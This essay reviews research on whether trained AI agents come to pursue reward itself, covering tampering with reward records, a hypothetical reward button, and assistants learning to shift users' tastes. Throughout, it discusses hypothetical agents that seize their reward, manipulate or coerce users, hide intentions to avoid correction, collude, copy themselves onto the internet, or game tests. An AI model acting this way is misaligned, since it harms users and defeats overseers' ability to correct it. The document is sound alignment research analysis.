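The assumption about bias seems the weakest for systems like today's assistants. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about computers and databases, so it can easily represent the idea that its reward is a stored number. But its choices might follow either this idea or the plainer one that it should book the flight. The researcher Alex Turner goes further and denies that training makes reward the agent's goal.

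Cohen replies that an agent can't become far better than people at getting reward without trying to get it. The video games he discusses support part of this reply. An agent that must discover the goal of a new game has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of success. But a user who asks for a flight has already stated the goal, and an agent could do that job very well without considering how anyone will record its performance.

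The interviewers also raised evolution, which selected people for having descendants without making most of them care how many they have. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and selects only on what actually happens. It has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A training algorithm with a model of the world could instead try out policies in imagined situations and discard those that miss reward. This is a reason to expect future algorithms to produce agents that pursue reward more closely, provided that developers train them on imagined chances to tamper.

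A chatbot whose policy stays fixed between releases has no reward channel to take over while it talks to users. Cohen says such an assistant might still treat praise like "perfect, that's great" as evidence of success. It could then have a reason to interfere with what its microphone picks up. The argument applies to any observation the agent uses to learn its goal, though the agent has much less to gain from interfering with a written instruction it reads once than with a continuing stream of ratings.

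### What an agent cannot learn from reward alone

Cohen's agent stops pursuing the user's satisfaction after a successful test. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows that an agent could fail its user even if it were trying to pursue the intended reward. In the paper's model, each state of the world has a true reward, which is the intended one, and an observed reward. A state is corrupt if the two differ. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

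They measure failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew the real situation from the start. If the reward can be corrupted in any way, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. A robot that distrusts its reward in the shower and bakes cakes instead has no reason to think the reward for cakes is more reliable.

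Everitt and colleagues then made the problem easier by limiting the number of corrupt states, making good states plentiful and letting the agent move freely between states. An ordinary reward maximiser could still do almost as badly as possible, and so could an agent that used observed reward only as evidence about true reward. The second agent could not tell which states were corrupt, so it settled on whichever observed value seemed the best sign of true reward, and a corrupt state could display that value. With 100 states, the worst-case regret approached 0.99 per step out of a maximum of 1.

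Information about a state helps when it comes from outside that state. Suppose two states, A and B, have rewards of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them is corrupt.

| What the agent can see | Observed rewards | True rewards still possible (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Each state's reward only from within that state | A: 0; B: 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Both rewards from either state | From A: 0 and 1; from B: 0 and 1 | (0, 1) only |

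In the second row, any other answer would require both states to give false reports. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that if at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* states. With more than 2*q* states, the accurate reports will outnumber the false ones. They call this *decoupled* feedback.

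A user who believes a false flight confirmation rates the conversation from inside the corrupt state. Someone with the airline's records can judge the same conversation from outside that state, and so can the user if asked beforehand whether a false confirmation would be acceptable. Everitt and colleagues recommend combining several sources, and they favour careful human evaluations given under safe conditions and stories, which can describe the value of almost any situation. Watching what people do helps less because it mostly shows the value of states within their immediate reach. The proof concerns errors that depend on the agent's state when it receives the report, so it does not cover a judge who makes the same mistake in every state.

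When richer feedback isn't available, they suggest *quantilisation*, in which the agent picks at random from all states whose observed reward passes a threshold. If only 0.1% of states are corrupt and good ones are common, the expected loss is at most about 0.06 per step. They tested this in a small grid with several good squares, worth 0.9, and one corrupt square that displayed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. The table gives averages over 100 runs of a million steps each.

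| Agent | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, a standard method | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax, which favours high-value actions but chooses with some randomness | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, with a threshold of 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

The quantilising agent's true reward varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.32, because it sometimes picked the corrupt square. The Q-learning agent found that square by chance and stayed because the reward was high. Its failure is good evidence that observed reward can rise while true reward vanishes, but the agent had no model of how its reward was produced and did not plan to take control of anything.

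### Byrnes's reward button

Steven Byrnes's *Reward button alignment* (2025) gives a different account of how an agent would come to want something close to its reward. He considers an agent that learns a model of the world and a *value function*, which estimates how much reward a situation will lead to. The agent compares plans using the value function. The actual reward arrives only after the agent has acted, and then corrects the value function.

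Suppose developers connect the reward to a button on the wall. Byrnes expects the agent to want them to press it, much as someone who has tried an addictive drug wants more. He regards this as an easy case, although many researchers think it is hard to predict what goal training will produce. The press is a conspicuous event that comes immediately before every reward, so the learning algorithm will readily assign it a high value. "Being helpful" is much harder to pick out, because it takes many forms and no single event marks it.

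For this to work, Byrnes says, the agent must already understand the world fairly well and must see the press, perhaps on video. It must also experience presses itself, because being told about the button would not update its value function. He thinks a few would be enough, just as one delicious meal can send a person back to a restaurant by a complicated route. Other sources of reward, such as curiosity, must be weak or absent.

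This agent could do a lot of useful work. Byrnes imagines giving it $100,000 and promising to press the button if he can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. He would wait a year after the withdrawal before pressing it, so that lawyers and accountants could check for crimes or other tricks. The agent would have reason to behave well even though it cared nothing for him, as long as it trusted the promise and couldn't get the button pressed any other way. The user wouldn't need to understand how it made the money.

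The arrangement stops working when it becomes easier for the agent to manipulate the user or take the button than to do the work. Developers could ask the agent for a better way to align AI before that happens, but it might produce a plan that convinces them but doesn't work. They could have two copies of the agent debate the plan. Byrnes objects that both copies would want control of their buttons and might cooperate to get it.

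What the agent would do with the button is less clear. Byrnes suggests that it might force people to press it, drug them into wanting to, build a robot for the job or make more buttons. He can't say which, because the value function would be applied to situations unlike any it had learned from. A commenter argued that an agent might instead come to want a mental state associated with the press, or might try to rid itself of the craving. Byrnes replied that people fight addictions because they have other desires, which his set-up would have removed. His reply better addresses the possibility that the agent would resist the craving than the possibility that it would want something subtly different.

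Developers could remove the agent's obvious target by hiding the reward button. They could pause the agent after it sends an email, score the email, and resume the agent with the reward already applied, so that it comes to find sending good emails attractive. Byrnes still expects such an agent to seek power, beginning by copying itself onto the internet, but not because it wants the button.

### Byrnes's criticism of Silver and Sutton

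In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes applies similar reasoning to Silver and Sutton's plan for an agent whose reward combines measurements and adapts to the user's satisfaction. He argues that a powerful agent could exploit the measurements. An agent told to improve someone's fitness could force them to exercise or attach their step counter to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner.

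Byrnes thinks adjusting the weights would not help if every available combination of measurements is dangerous when a powerful agent maximises it. He compares choosing among 100 measurements to moving around in a "100-dimensional snake pit". Making the user's feedback the overall objective, as Silver and Sutton's footnote allows, would give the agent a reason to force the user to give better feedback, or to modify the user so that they give it.

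Silver and Sutton expect people to become concerned about a bad reward and correct it in time. Byrnes agrees that developers can currently fix a misbehaving agent by switching it off, changing the reward and trying again. He expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for instance by hiding its intentions. They therefore disagree partly about whether people could still change the reward by the time they noticed a problem.

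He does not make the same prediction about current chatbots, which he thinks get most of their behaviour from imitating human text. He says that goals lasting only an hour would also reduce the danger, but would prevent the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

Byrnes's list of exploits shows what would score well under the proposed rewards, but an agent would not necessarily choose those exploits. On his own account, the value function selects plans, and it can disagree with the reward in new situations. He acknowledges that errors in the reward and in the value function might cancel out, but considers this unlikely and says that Silver and Sutton give no reason to expect it. He makes a strong case that they need to give one. Whether the agent would coerce its users, though, depends on how the value function handles situations that never came up in training.

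### Giving the agent its reward

If an agent wants only a high number, developers could give it one. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes doing this for as long as the agent isn't caught undermining its developers' control. After each task, developers would calculate a training update with a reward of 1 but never deploy the updated model. This would cost little and would not change the deployed agent, but it would satisfy only an agent that doesn't care whether the updated model is deployed.

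In the example of the assistant with a long future, this amounts to raising *u*. If the agent gets 99% of the most it could want and is 95% confident that the rewards will continue, seizure is worthwhile only when its chance of success exceeds about 94%. For an assistant that averages 0.6 from honest ratings, the threshold is near 60%.

Nick Bostrom proposed a related scheme in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Byrnes quotes at length. Secret strings of numbers would serve as reward tokens that the AI could not forge. The first token would give the AI 99% of all the value it could ever get from tokens, the second 99% of what remained, and so on, so the AI would have little reason to risk the next token for the sake of later ones. Bostrom warned that the AI might not trust people to keep giving it tokens, or to recognise good work. Byrnes adds that nobody knows how to give an AI a chosen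 final goal, though he thinks training could make an AI want tokens.

Guaranteeing the agent almost full reward whatever the user thinks leaves it little incentive to please the user, which is the incentive a user-satisfaction reward is supposed to create. Redwood Research suggests adding a small bonus for good work, or relying on whatever genuine helpfulness the agent has. The second option could improve work that is hard to check, because the agent would no longer gain by making poor work look good. But the agent might also become lazy, and training it to try harder might make it want more than developers can easily give.

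Redwood Research describes an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% dangerously ambitious. Once developers have satisfied the easy part, the ambition could direct most of the AI's behavior. The proposal also offers no protection when an AI is almost certain that it can take control. Cohen's agent would fight to reduce a one-in-a-million risk tenfold, so it would not accept 99% certainty.

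Finding out what an AI wants is also hard. Redwood Research offered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a $50 charity donation, with $5 more for good work, and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one of two trials it reluctantly took the donation, and in the other it chose neither. It generally denied having preferences. This is weak evidence either way, since a model that wanted reward might expect developers to disapprove and so hide it.

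### What would count against the view

Good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence against this view, because an agent that wanted reward would also behave well while it had little chance of seizing it. A more informative test would use a capable planner that still receives rewards, understands how its computer records them and can easily raise them. If it believed that nobody would find out, but still left the record alone and kept working for the user, that would be evidence against the view. The evidence would be stronger if agents trained by many different methods did the same, each giving up substantial reward.

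Byrnes's set-up would be an especially hard test, since he expects it to produce a desire for the button if anything does. His prediction would be wrong if an agent had seen many presses, had no competing rewards and still cared more about the tasks than the presses. Cohen's argument allows for agents with a strong bias towards the distal model, but it would be much weaker if that bias appeared regularly in general-purpose agents whose designers had done nothing special to create it.

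Tampering would not automatically confirm the view either, because an agent that happened to find a way to change its score during training, and earned reward for it, might keep doing it from habit. Stronger evidence would be an agent that worked out a route to its reward that had never earned it anything, and gave up easy rewards to take it.

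## The view that reward forms habits and does not become the goal

Cohen and Byrnes both describe an agent that compares plans by the reward it expects from each. In 2022 Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning has no general tendency to produce such an agent. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, and that computation need not involve reward. If an assistant works out which flight suits the user and then gets a thumbs-up, training strengthens its habit of working that out.

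Turner argues that reward is "not the optimization target". He tests this with a choice, which for the assistant would be between getting a thumbs-up without making the booking and making the booking without getting a thumbs-up. If an agent reliably chooses the thumbs-up, he calls it a reward optimiser, regardless of how it works internally. He expected trained agents to have at most a weak, secondary interest in reward.

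He also denies that a reward function expresses how good different outcomes are. In his view, developers who ask whether user satisfaction is safe to maximise are worrying about something the agent won't do, and should instead ask what habits the ratings will build. Those habits may still be bad. An assistant that got thumbs-ups for false confirmations will make more false confirmations, even if getting thumbs-ups is not its goal.

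*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* makes the more cautious claim that running a policy trained by current methods doesn't *necessarily* give a system that acts to maximise the reward function. This claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open how often training does produce such a system. The post adds that researchers who design the algorithms do pursue high reward, because they keep the methods that score best. Turner replied that this extra selection was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward.

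### What a reward does to the policy

Turner's argument mainly concerns *policy gradient* methods, which adjust the policy directly. In REINFORCE, the simplest of them, each action leads to the update

change in the policy's settings = learning rate × reward × gradient of log(probability of the action).

The gradient is the direction in which to adjust the network's settings to make the action taken more likely. The training program multiplies the gradient by the reward to determine how far to move the settings, so the policy doesn't need to observe the reward or have any concept of it.

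Turner illustrates the process with the example of someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would have strengthened that thought too, and with enough repetition they might come to care mainly about reward. Turner accepts that reward can become a goal, but he thinks the most direct route starts with an agent that already makes some decisions for the sake of reward.

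He asks why anyone should expect this at the start of training. Suppose a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin in a blue room. Blue walls are present every time it gets the reward, but few people would predict that it will come to pursue blue walls.

One answer is that training selects for policies that get high reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot's target is the only red object in the room, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Cohen relies on a similar ambiguity when he contrasts the distal and proximal models. But unlike a robot that only wants the rubbish in the bin, his agent has a reason to test which model is right.

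Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward. Turner points out that these proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. Such an agent would eventually travel to the other side of the world if the reward there were large enough. A real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself, so he thinks the theorems are of little use for predicting what real agents will pursue.

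### The webcam and the smile

Later in 2022, Turner posed a thought experiment close to Hibbard's proposal. A future algorithm trains a large neural network to control an agent in the real world. A person watches through a webcam, which the agent doesn't know about at first, and presses a reward button whenever the agent makes them smile. The tasks get harder until the agent is generally intelligent, and Turner asked what goals it would then have.

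Turner considers two familiar answers. The first is that the agent kills the person and presses the button forever, which he calls possible but improbable. The second is that it paralyses the person's face into a smile. He objects that this assumes training has given the agent one dominant aim, and that this aim matches how people describe the experiment.

He predicts many drives instead, each active in particular situations and aimed at things that accompanied reward in the past. For example, the agent might tell a joke whenever it is near a person. He gave an 80% probability to the claim that it is very hard to train an agent whose considered aims include only commonly proposed quantities, such as the number of happy people or the amount of reward. The agent might also care about something like how often it has to look at a cube in a blue room.

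Turner still thought that something would probably go wrong, though he could imagine outcomes that were bad but not horrible. He complained that researchers were designing elaborate feedback schemes without knowing what this simple one would produce.

### Many drives or a few aims

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that training favours compact policies, which depend on only a few of a network's adjustable settings. The other settings can take almost any value, so many more versions of the network behave that way and training is more likely to find one. A long list of separate drives takes up more settings than a general problem-solving method combined with a few simple aims. Wentworth guessed that human values come from only tens of simple sources.

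The agent's aims would have to earn it nearly all the available reward during training, but he didn't conclude that it would want the button or the smile, because other simple aims might earn it just as much.

Turner answered that a network would waste time by searching for the best plan in every situation when it could store shortcuts. He added that humans, the only general intelligences available to study, don't search in every situation for the best way to serve one simple aim. A short computer program can also be hard for a neural network to represent, because information passes through the network's layers only once. This point is weaker here because Turner's imaginary agent has a memory that carries over from one step to the next.

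Wentworth then explained that he meant a reusable routine that can take almost any goal and work out how to achieve it, with shortcuts where they help, rather than constant search. Turner said he had roughly the same thing in mind. The remaining dispute was about where the goals come from. Another participant suggested that a compact rule could produce different goals in different situations, much as someone who likes winning tries to checkmate in chess and to score in football. Whether that person has one aim or several depends partly on how the aims are described, so compactness doesn't settle the question.

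Variety in training may matter more. One participant agreed with Turner about an agent trained only on smiles, but expected training on a huge range of tasks to produce general search with simple aims. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a related case for expecting reward-seeking, which it describes as a simple goal that doesn't require extra reasoning about how to reach some further end. The rule "find out what scores well here" applies equally to flights, sonnets and mazes, but "do what the user asked" is about as short and applies almost as widely. Redwood Research also argues that the reasons for expecting reward-seeking support other motives. It draws on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which uses a causal graph to relate an AI's possible motives to the selection pressures on them and finds three main families of maximally fit motives.

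### Why an early habit might last

Even if reward would make a better target, the agent may never switch to it. Early in training, an agent with a poor understanding of the world can learn only from things close to its own actions, such as telling a joke. By the time it understands the button, it may already have habits that earn most of the available reward.

An invented example shows how slow the change could be. An assistant earns an average reward of 0.8 for honest work, and would earn 1 for altering its stored ratings. Let *q* be the probability that it alters them on a given task. If the policy has a single setting, the log-odds of *q*, REINFORCE changes that setting on average by

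learning rate × *q* × (1 − *q*) × (1 − 0.8).

The factor *q* appears because training can reinforce only what the agent does. With a learning rate of 0.1, and assuming that every update matches the average, an assistant that initially alters the ratings on one task in a hundred would alter them on half of its tasks after about 5,400 tasks. If it starts at one in a million, it needs about 50 million tasks. An assistant that never alters the ratings would not learn to, even though the extra reward for doing so is the same in all three cases.

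A commenter on the thought experiment gave a second reason for delay, which is that the agent may not readily replace a proven habit with an untested one. If its habits already earn 90% of the maximum reward, no alternative can be more than about 1.1 times as good, and that may not be enough to displace them. An alternative ten times as good probably would be enough. The commenter thought the agent in the smile experiment was unlikely to end up valuing either the smile or the button press, and more likely to value something earlier in the chain, possibly something very strange, that tended to make the person smile.

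This argument is weaker when ordinary work earns little reward. If an agent were rewarded with the rare hearts from Meta's users, forging one for every message could multiply its reward by about a thousand, far more than the factor of 1.1 that an established habit might withstand.

Turner gives another reason to expect early aims to last. A robot that cares about putting rubbish in the bin can foresee that pressing its own reward button would train it to press the button again and put less rubbish in the bin, so it would leave the button alone. A commenter described a similar case, which Turner considered plausible, of an agent trained on human approval. Approval first reinforces honesty and kindness. When the agent later realises that tricking people would also earn approval, it doesn't trick them because it doesn't want to become an agent that does.

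The commenter doubted the story too, because training in a complicated environment should also reinforce trying new things in case they turn out well, which could lead the agent towards subtle manipulation. Turner expected the agent to refine this habit into trying new things that don't threaten its existing values. But the agent would have to notice the threat, and it may not notice manipulation that starts as slightly warmer praise. Such manipulation could become a habit before the agent has any reason to avoid it.

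### Agents that plan

A *model-free* learner repeats actions that reward has strengthened, without predicting their consequences, while a *model-based* learner chooses actions by predicting what they will lead to. If someone moves the food in a maze, a model-free learner keeps returning to the old place until enough failures have changed its habits, but a model-based learner can go straight to the new place once it finds out about the move.

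The difference matters most for tampering. A planner that judges outcomes by predicted reward can choose a way of getting reward that it has never tried, so the factor *q* does not protect against tampering. Byrnes's argument in *Reward button alignment* is about such planners. Turner accepts that AIXI would maximise reward, but considers AIXI a poor guide to real agents.

A system can plan without planning for reward. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, simulates future positions and favours moves that its network estimates are likely to win. It simulates only the game, so it cannot plan to alter the result on the computer. A simpler method, *best-of-n* sampling, does search for reward each time it runs. It generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score from a reward model. With enough samples, it will find answers that the reward model wrongly rates highly,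 whatever habits the underlying policy has.

A model-free algorithm can also produce a policy that adapts to reward. Suppose a game has two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. REINFORCE trains a simple network, which receives no information about past rewards, to pull the left lever. If the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one until further training changes it. Suppose instead that the network has a memory and sees its past rewards, and that the rewarded lever switches from time to time during training. After a switch, the trained network may pull the wrong lever about five times and then change to the other without any update to its weights, because it has learned a strategy for finding reward.

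This is a strong objection to any argument that infers an agent's aims directly from the type of training algorithm. It doesn't show that the second network would tamper, because in its game finding the reward and finding the right lever are the same task, and the network could have learned to do either. The example is most relevant to assistants that can see how users respond.

### Agents that have read about reward

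Part of Turner's 2022 argument was that, for reward to become an agent's main goal, the agent would probably have to start pursuing it early in training, when it wouldn't yet know what reward was. Language models don't fit this description, because they are trained on text about reinforcement learning, and about AI systems that seize their reward, before their own reinforcement learning begins.

A model might recognise its situation as the "make people smile" task it has read about, and reach for the button because that is what the AI does in such stories. If this earned reward, training would strengthen the behaviour. In the invented example, reading such stories could raise the starting value of *q* from one in a million to something much larger.

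Turner had earlier replied that knowing about reward is different from wanting it, just as people can know about their brain's reward system without making it their main concern. That is true, but his theory says that reward strengthens the thoughts that come before it, and a model that knows about reward can have thoughts about reward, which reward could then strengthen. In 2025 he conceded the point and withdrew the argument from timing. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models may absorb the stereotype that clever AIs always chase reward.

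He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimiser unless developers try to make one. He would count himself wrong if a published result showed a system, in varied settings, choosing reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time and trying to influence the reward signal itself. He also makes a prediction about whether this would still happen in a model that had read nothing about AI. Testing that would help separate the effect of the training from the effect of what the model had read.

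Turner does not count ordinary cheating as evidence against his view. A coding model that writes the expected test answers into its program, instead of solving the problem, has found an unintended way to do the task but has not altered its reward. A commenter on *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* draws a similar distinction between maximising what the reward function was written to score and maximising the number it sends to the agent. An assistant could try hard to do whatever graders like without wanting to change a stored rating. The difference may not matter much to its users, since graders can like flattery and convincing lies.

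The same post uses a thought experiment to show why an agent's motives are hard to infer from its behaviour. Aliens train a captive human to predict alien text, and operate on the human's brain after each mistake. The human notices a card with the answers and copies them to avoid surgery and finish training. The human gets a nearly perfect score without valuing the score. A commenter objected that the human arrives with values, while an AI starts with none. This objection is weaker for a language model, which may have picked up some aims from text.

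Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks will be rewarded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) and the accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), they found that this dependence grew during the reinforcement learning of an OpenAI model without safety training. Fixed habits alone don't easily explain this increase, although the measure also counts models that seek a grader's approval as a means to something else.

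The two views differ most clearly about an agent that can secretly alter its users' stored ratings but has never earned reward that way.

| Situation | If reward has formed habits | If the agent wants reward |
|---|---|---|
| It gets its first chance to alter the ratings | It carries on with its work, unless the chance resembles a trick that paid before | It alters them |
| It can have a booking with no rating, or a top rating with no booking | It does what usually earned ratings, such as making the booking | It takes the rating |
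| It learns that the ratings have moved to another computer | It works as before | It looks for a way into the new computer |
| It alters a rating by accident during training, and this earns reward | It becomes more likely to do the same in similar situations | It also looks for other ways to raise its ratings |

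## The view that the agent will learn to change the user

The user is part of the agent's environment, so an assistant trained on months of satisfaction ratings can learn to make its user easy to please, much as a chess program learns to reach positions from which it usually wins. The assistant can do this without access to the computer that records the ratings and without having reward as a goal. The *influence incentive* is the increase in expected reward that the agent would get from changing the user in this way.

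This view is compatible with Turner's claim that reward forms habits. Suppose an assistant happens to talk a user out of caring about direct flights, and the user gives better ratings for weeks afterward. If training credits the conversation with those later ratings, it will strengthen the assistant's habit of having such conversations, whether or not the policy represents ratings. This would be the problem Hibbard conceded in 2012.

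*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) explains how this differs from altering the reward. Recommender systems choose which posts or videos to show someone, and often earn reward for each click. If a system makes a user more interested in politics and then shows political posts, the reward per click stays the same and nobody has altered the record, but the user's response has changed. Protecting the computer that calculates the reward therefore doesn't prevent the system from changing the user.

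### Feedback tampering in a causal diagram

Everitt and colleagues (2021) treat feedback tampering as a way of tampering with the reward function, the program that turns events into a number. If users' feedback trains this program, an agent that influences the feedback also influences the program. In a causal diagram, one path runs from the agent's action to the next version of the reward function and then to later rewards. Designers would prefer the agent to gain reward only through the path where its action improves the world and the reward function scores that improvement.

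Their example is a grid where an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially favours rocks, and the user corrects it if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on two squares that change the reward for each kind of object. An ordinary reward maximiser sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

One remedy, similar to the one in *Embedded Agency*, is to have the agent score its plans with its current reward function. The agent then leaves the two squares alone, but it still avoids the user, because a corrected reward function would lead it to collect fewer rocks later. If designers also make the agent plan as if its reward function will never change, it stops avoiding the user and still leaves the squares alone. An assistant built this way would use its current record of the user's tastes to judge any plan to change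 them.

Two other designs try to learn what the user really wants:

- **Direct learning** treats feedback as evidence about a fixed intended reward. The agent gains only by making the feedback more informative, although it might do so by interrogating the user. Designers also have to specify how feedback relates to what people want, and feedback that the agent has tampered with may not fit their specification.
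- **Counterfactual reward** asks what the reward function would have become if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and waiting. Praise won by flattery wouldn't count, because the harmless policy doesn't flatter anyone.

These results depend on assumptions that a real user may not satisfy. For example, both learning designs assume that the feedback reveals nothing about how the world will respond to the agent. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that this can't hold for a recommender, because a user's interests determine the clicks that the system learns from. Planning with the user's current tastes avoids this assumption, but someone who became interested in politics independently would keep getting recommendations based on their old tastes. The designers would have to distinguish that change from one their system had caused.

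### When a change in the user pays

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops Everitt and colleagues' assumption that there is a fixed intended reward. In its model, a person's "cognitive state" covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can change the state as well as the outside world. The agent influences the person if their state develops differently from how it would have if the agent had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it influences the person.

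An invented example shows when influence pays. Good service satisfies a user at 0.6 a day. The assistant could instead spend ten days at 0.4 shifting the user's tastes, after which satisfaction would run at 0.9. Over *H* days, where *H* is at least 10, the totals are:

- **Good service:** 0.6*H*
- **Shifting the user's tastes:** 10 × 0.4 + 0.9 × (*H* − 10) = 0.9*H* − 5

The two totals are equal when 0.3*H* = 5, or at about 16.7 days. An agent that counts reward over 16 days gets more from good service (9.6 against 9.4). Over 17 days it gets more from the shift (10.3 against 10.2), and over a year the difference grows to 323.5 against 219. Many agents have no fixed cut-off and instead multiply the value of reward by a factor γ for each day of delay. These agents get more from the shift if γ¹⁰ is greater than 0.4, which means a γ above about 0.91.

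Making the shift more unpleasant only increases the number of days before it yields more total satisfaction. If the ten days brought no satisfaction, the threshold would rise to 30 days. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a finite setting with two cognitive states, no randomness and no way to reverse the change. If the long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best average available without it, an agent that adds up satisfaction as the user experiences it will have an incentive to cause the change when its horizon is long enough.

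This suggests training agents to look only a week ahead, which would work in the example. But some kinds of influence raise the reward immediately. Clickbait gets a click today and reduces trust later, so a recommender that looks one step ahead will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A language model trained on single answers has a similar problem. People judge an answer after reading it, so flattery, an authoritative tone or a missing fact can change their judgement within that one step. Shortening the horizon therefore prevents agents from learning to change someone gradually, but it can also leave the later harm from quick tricks out of the reward.

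### Whether the earlier or the later user should judge

At the end of the example the user is truly satisfied at 0.9 a day, so the ratings are accurate, but it is less clear that the user is better off. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

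The answer depends on which of the user's tastes, original or changed, we use to score each day. Suppose the user would originally rate good service at 0.6 and the new kind of service at 0.4, but would rate them at 0.5 and 0.9 after their tastes change. Suppose also that their tastes would not have changed without the assistant. The table shows the scores for 30 days under five of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

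| Objective | Tastes that judge | Good service | Shifting tastes | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's tastes on each day | 18 | 22 | Favours making people easy to please |
| Final reward | The user's tastes at the end | 18 | 27 | Ignores what the user wanted before the change |
| Initial reward | The user's tastes at the start | 18 | 12 | Can hold people to tastes they would have outgrown |
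| Natural shifts reward | The tastes the user would have had without the assistant | 18 | 12 | Gives no credit for helping people develop further |
| Myopic reward (first day only) | The user's tastes on that day | 0.6 | 0.4 | Allows influence that pays at once |

Judging outcomes by the user's earlier preferences gives the intuitively right answer here, but can go badly wrong in other cases. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will then hate the life. An agent that maximises reward as judged by his initial tastes will make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he becomes.

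Another case involves Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now values being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but would value it at +100 once converted. Under real-time reward, converting him yields more total reward than leaving him alone from the third step on. Most people would side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe a case where the influence seems desirable, so the mathematics alone can't settle whether to use Bob's original values or his later ones.

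Three remaining objectives are meant either to avoid the choice or to make it explicit. One forbids any change to how the person would have developed, which often leaves the agent with nothing to do. Another treats a single set of tastes as the correct one, a choice someone has to defend. The last, ParetoUD, allows only policies that every possible version of the person would rate at least as highly as inaction. If both versions of the user in the example valued having no assistant at 0.45 a day, inaction would score 13.5 over the 30 days. Good service would pass, scoring 18 with one version and 15 with the other, but the shift would fail because it scores only 12 by the original tastes. For Bob, however, only doing nothing passes.

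Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective risks either unwanted influence or excessive caution. Even so, one reason to discount the later user's approval in the 16.7-day example is that the agent would have produced it whether or not the change was good for the user. The agent chose the new tastes because they are easy to satisfy, so the approval is poor evidence that the change was good. The earlier user's objection doesn't have this problem, although it may rest on ignorance of what the new tastes would be like.

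### Recommenders that changed simulated users

Real users' tastes are hard to observe, so researchers have studied influence incentives with simulated users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examined whether a learner meant to ignore its future influence would do so. In one test, a learner repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always raised its immediate reward by half a point but lowered its reward on the next step by one point. A learner that counted only the present reward should have defected, and simple policy-gradient learners did.

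Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations the learners often cooperated. Each learner's own updates still didn't account for future rewards, but the copying favoured learners that had benefited from their earlier choices. Q-learning sometimes failed even without copying. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, because its past and present choices were correlated.

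Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news service in which a recommender predicted what users would click. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. They ran 20 trials with 20 learners each. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. When the two methods were equally accurate, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only if accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that only fairly capable recommenders could exploit the opportunity to influence users.

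One attempted fix moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the news service. The finding matters for chatbots trained on single answers, because a company that keeps whichever version retains the most users could reward long-term influence that the training ignores.

Kasirzadeh and Evans gave a Q-learning recommender a more direct opportunity to change its users. It made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned reward for clicks. There were five types of user, such as "strong left" users, who initially clicked on left-wing posts 40% of the time and on the others 10% of the time. Showing partisan users posts from the opposing side made them more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit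 of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

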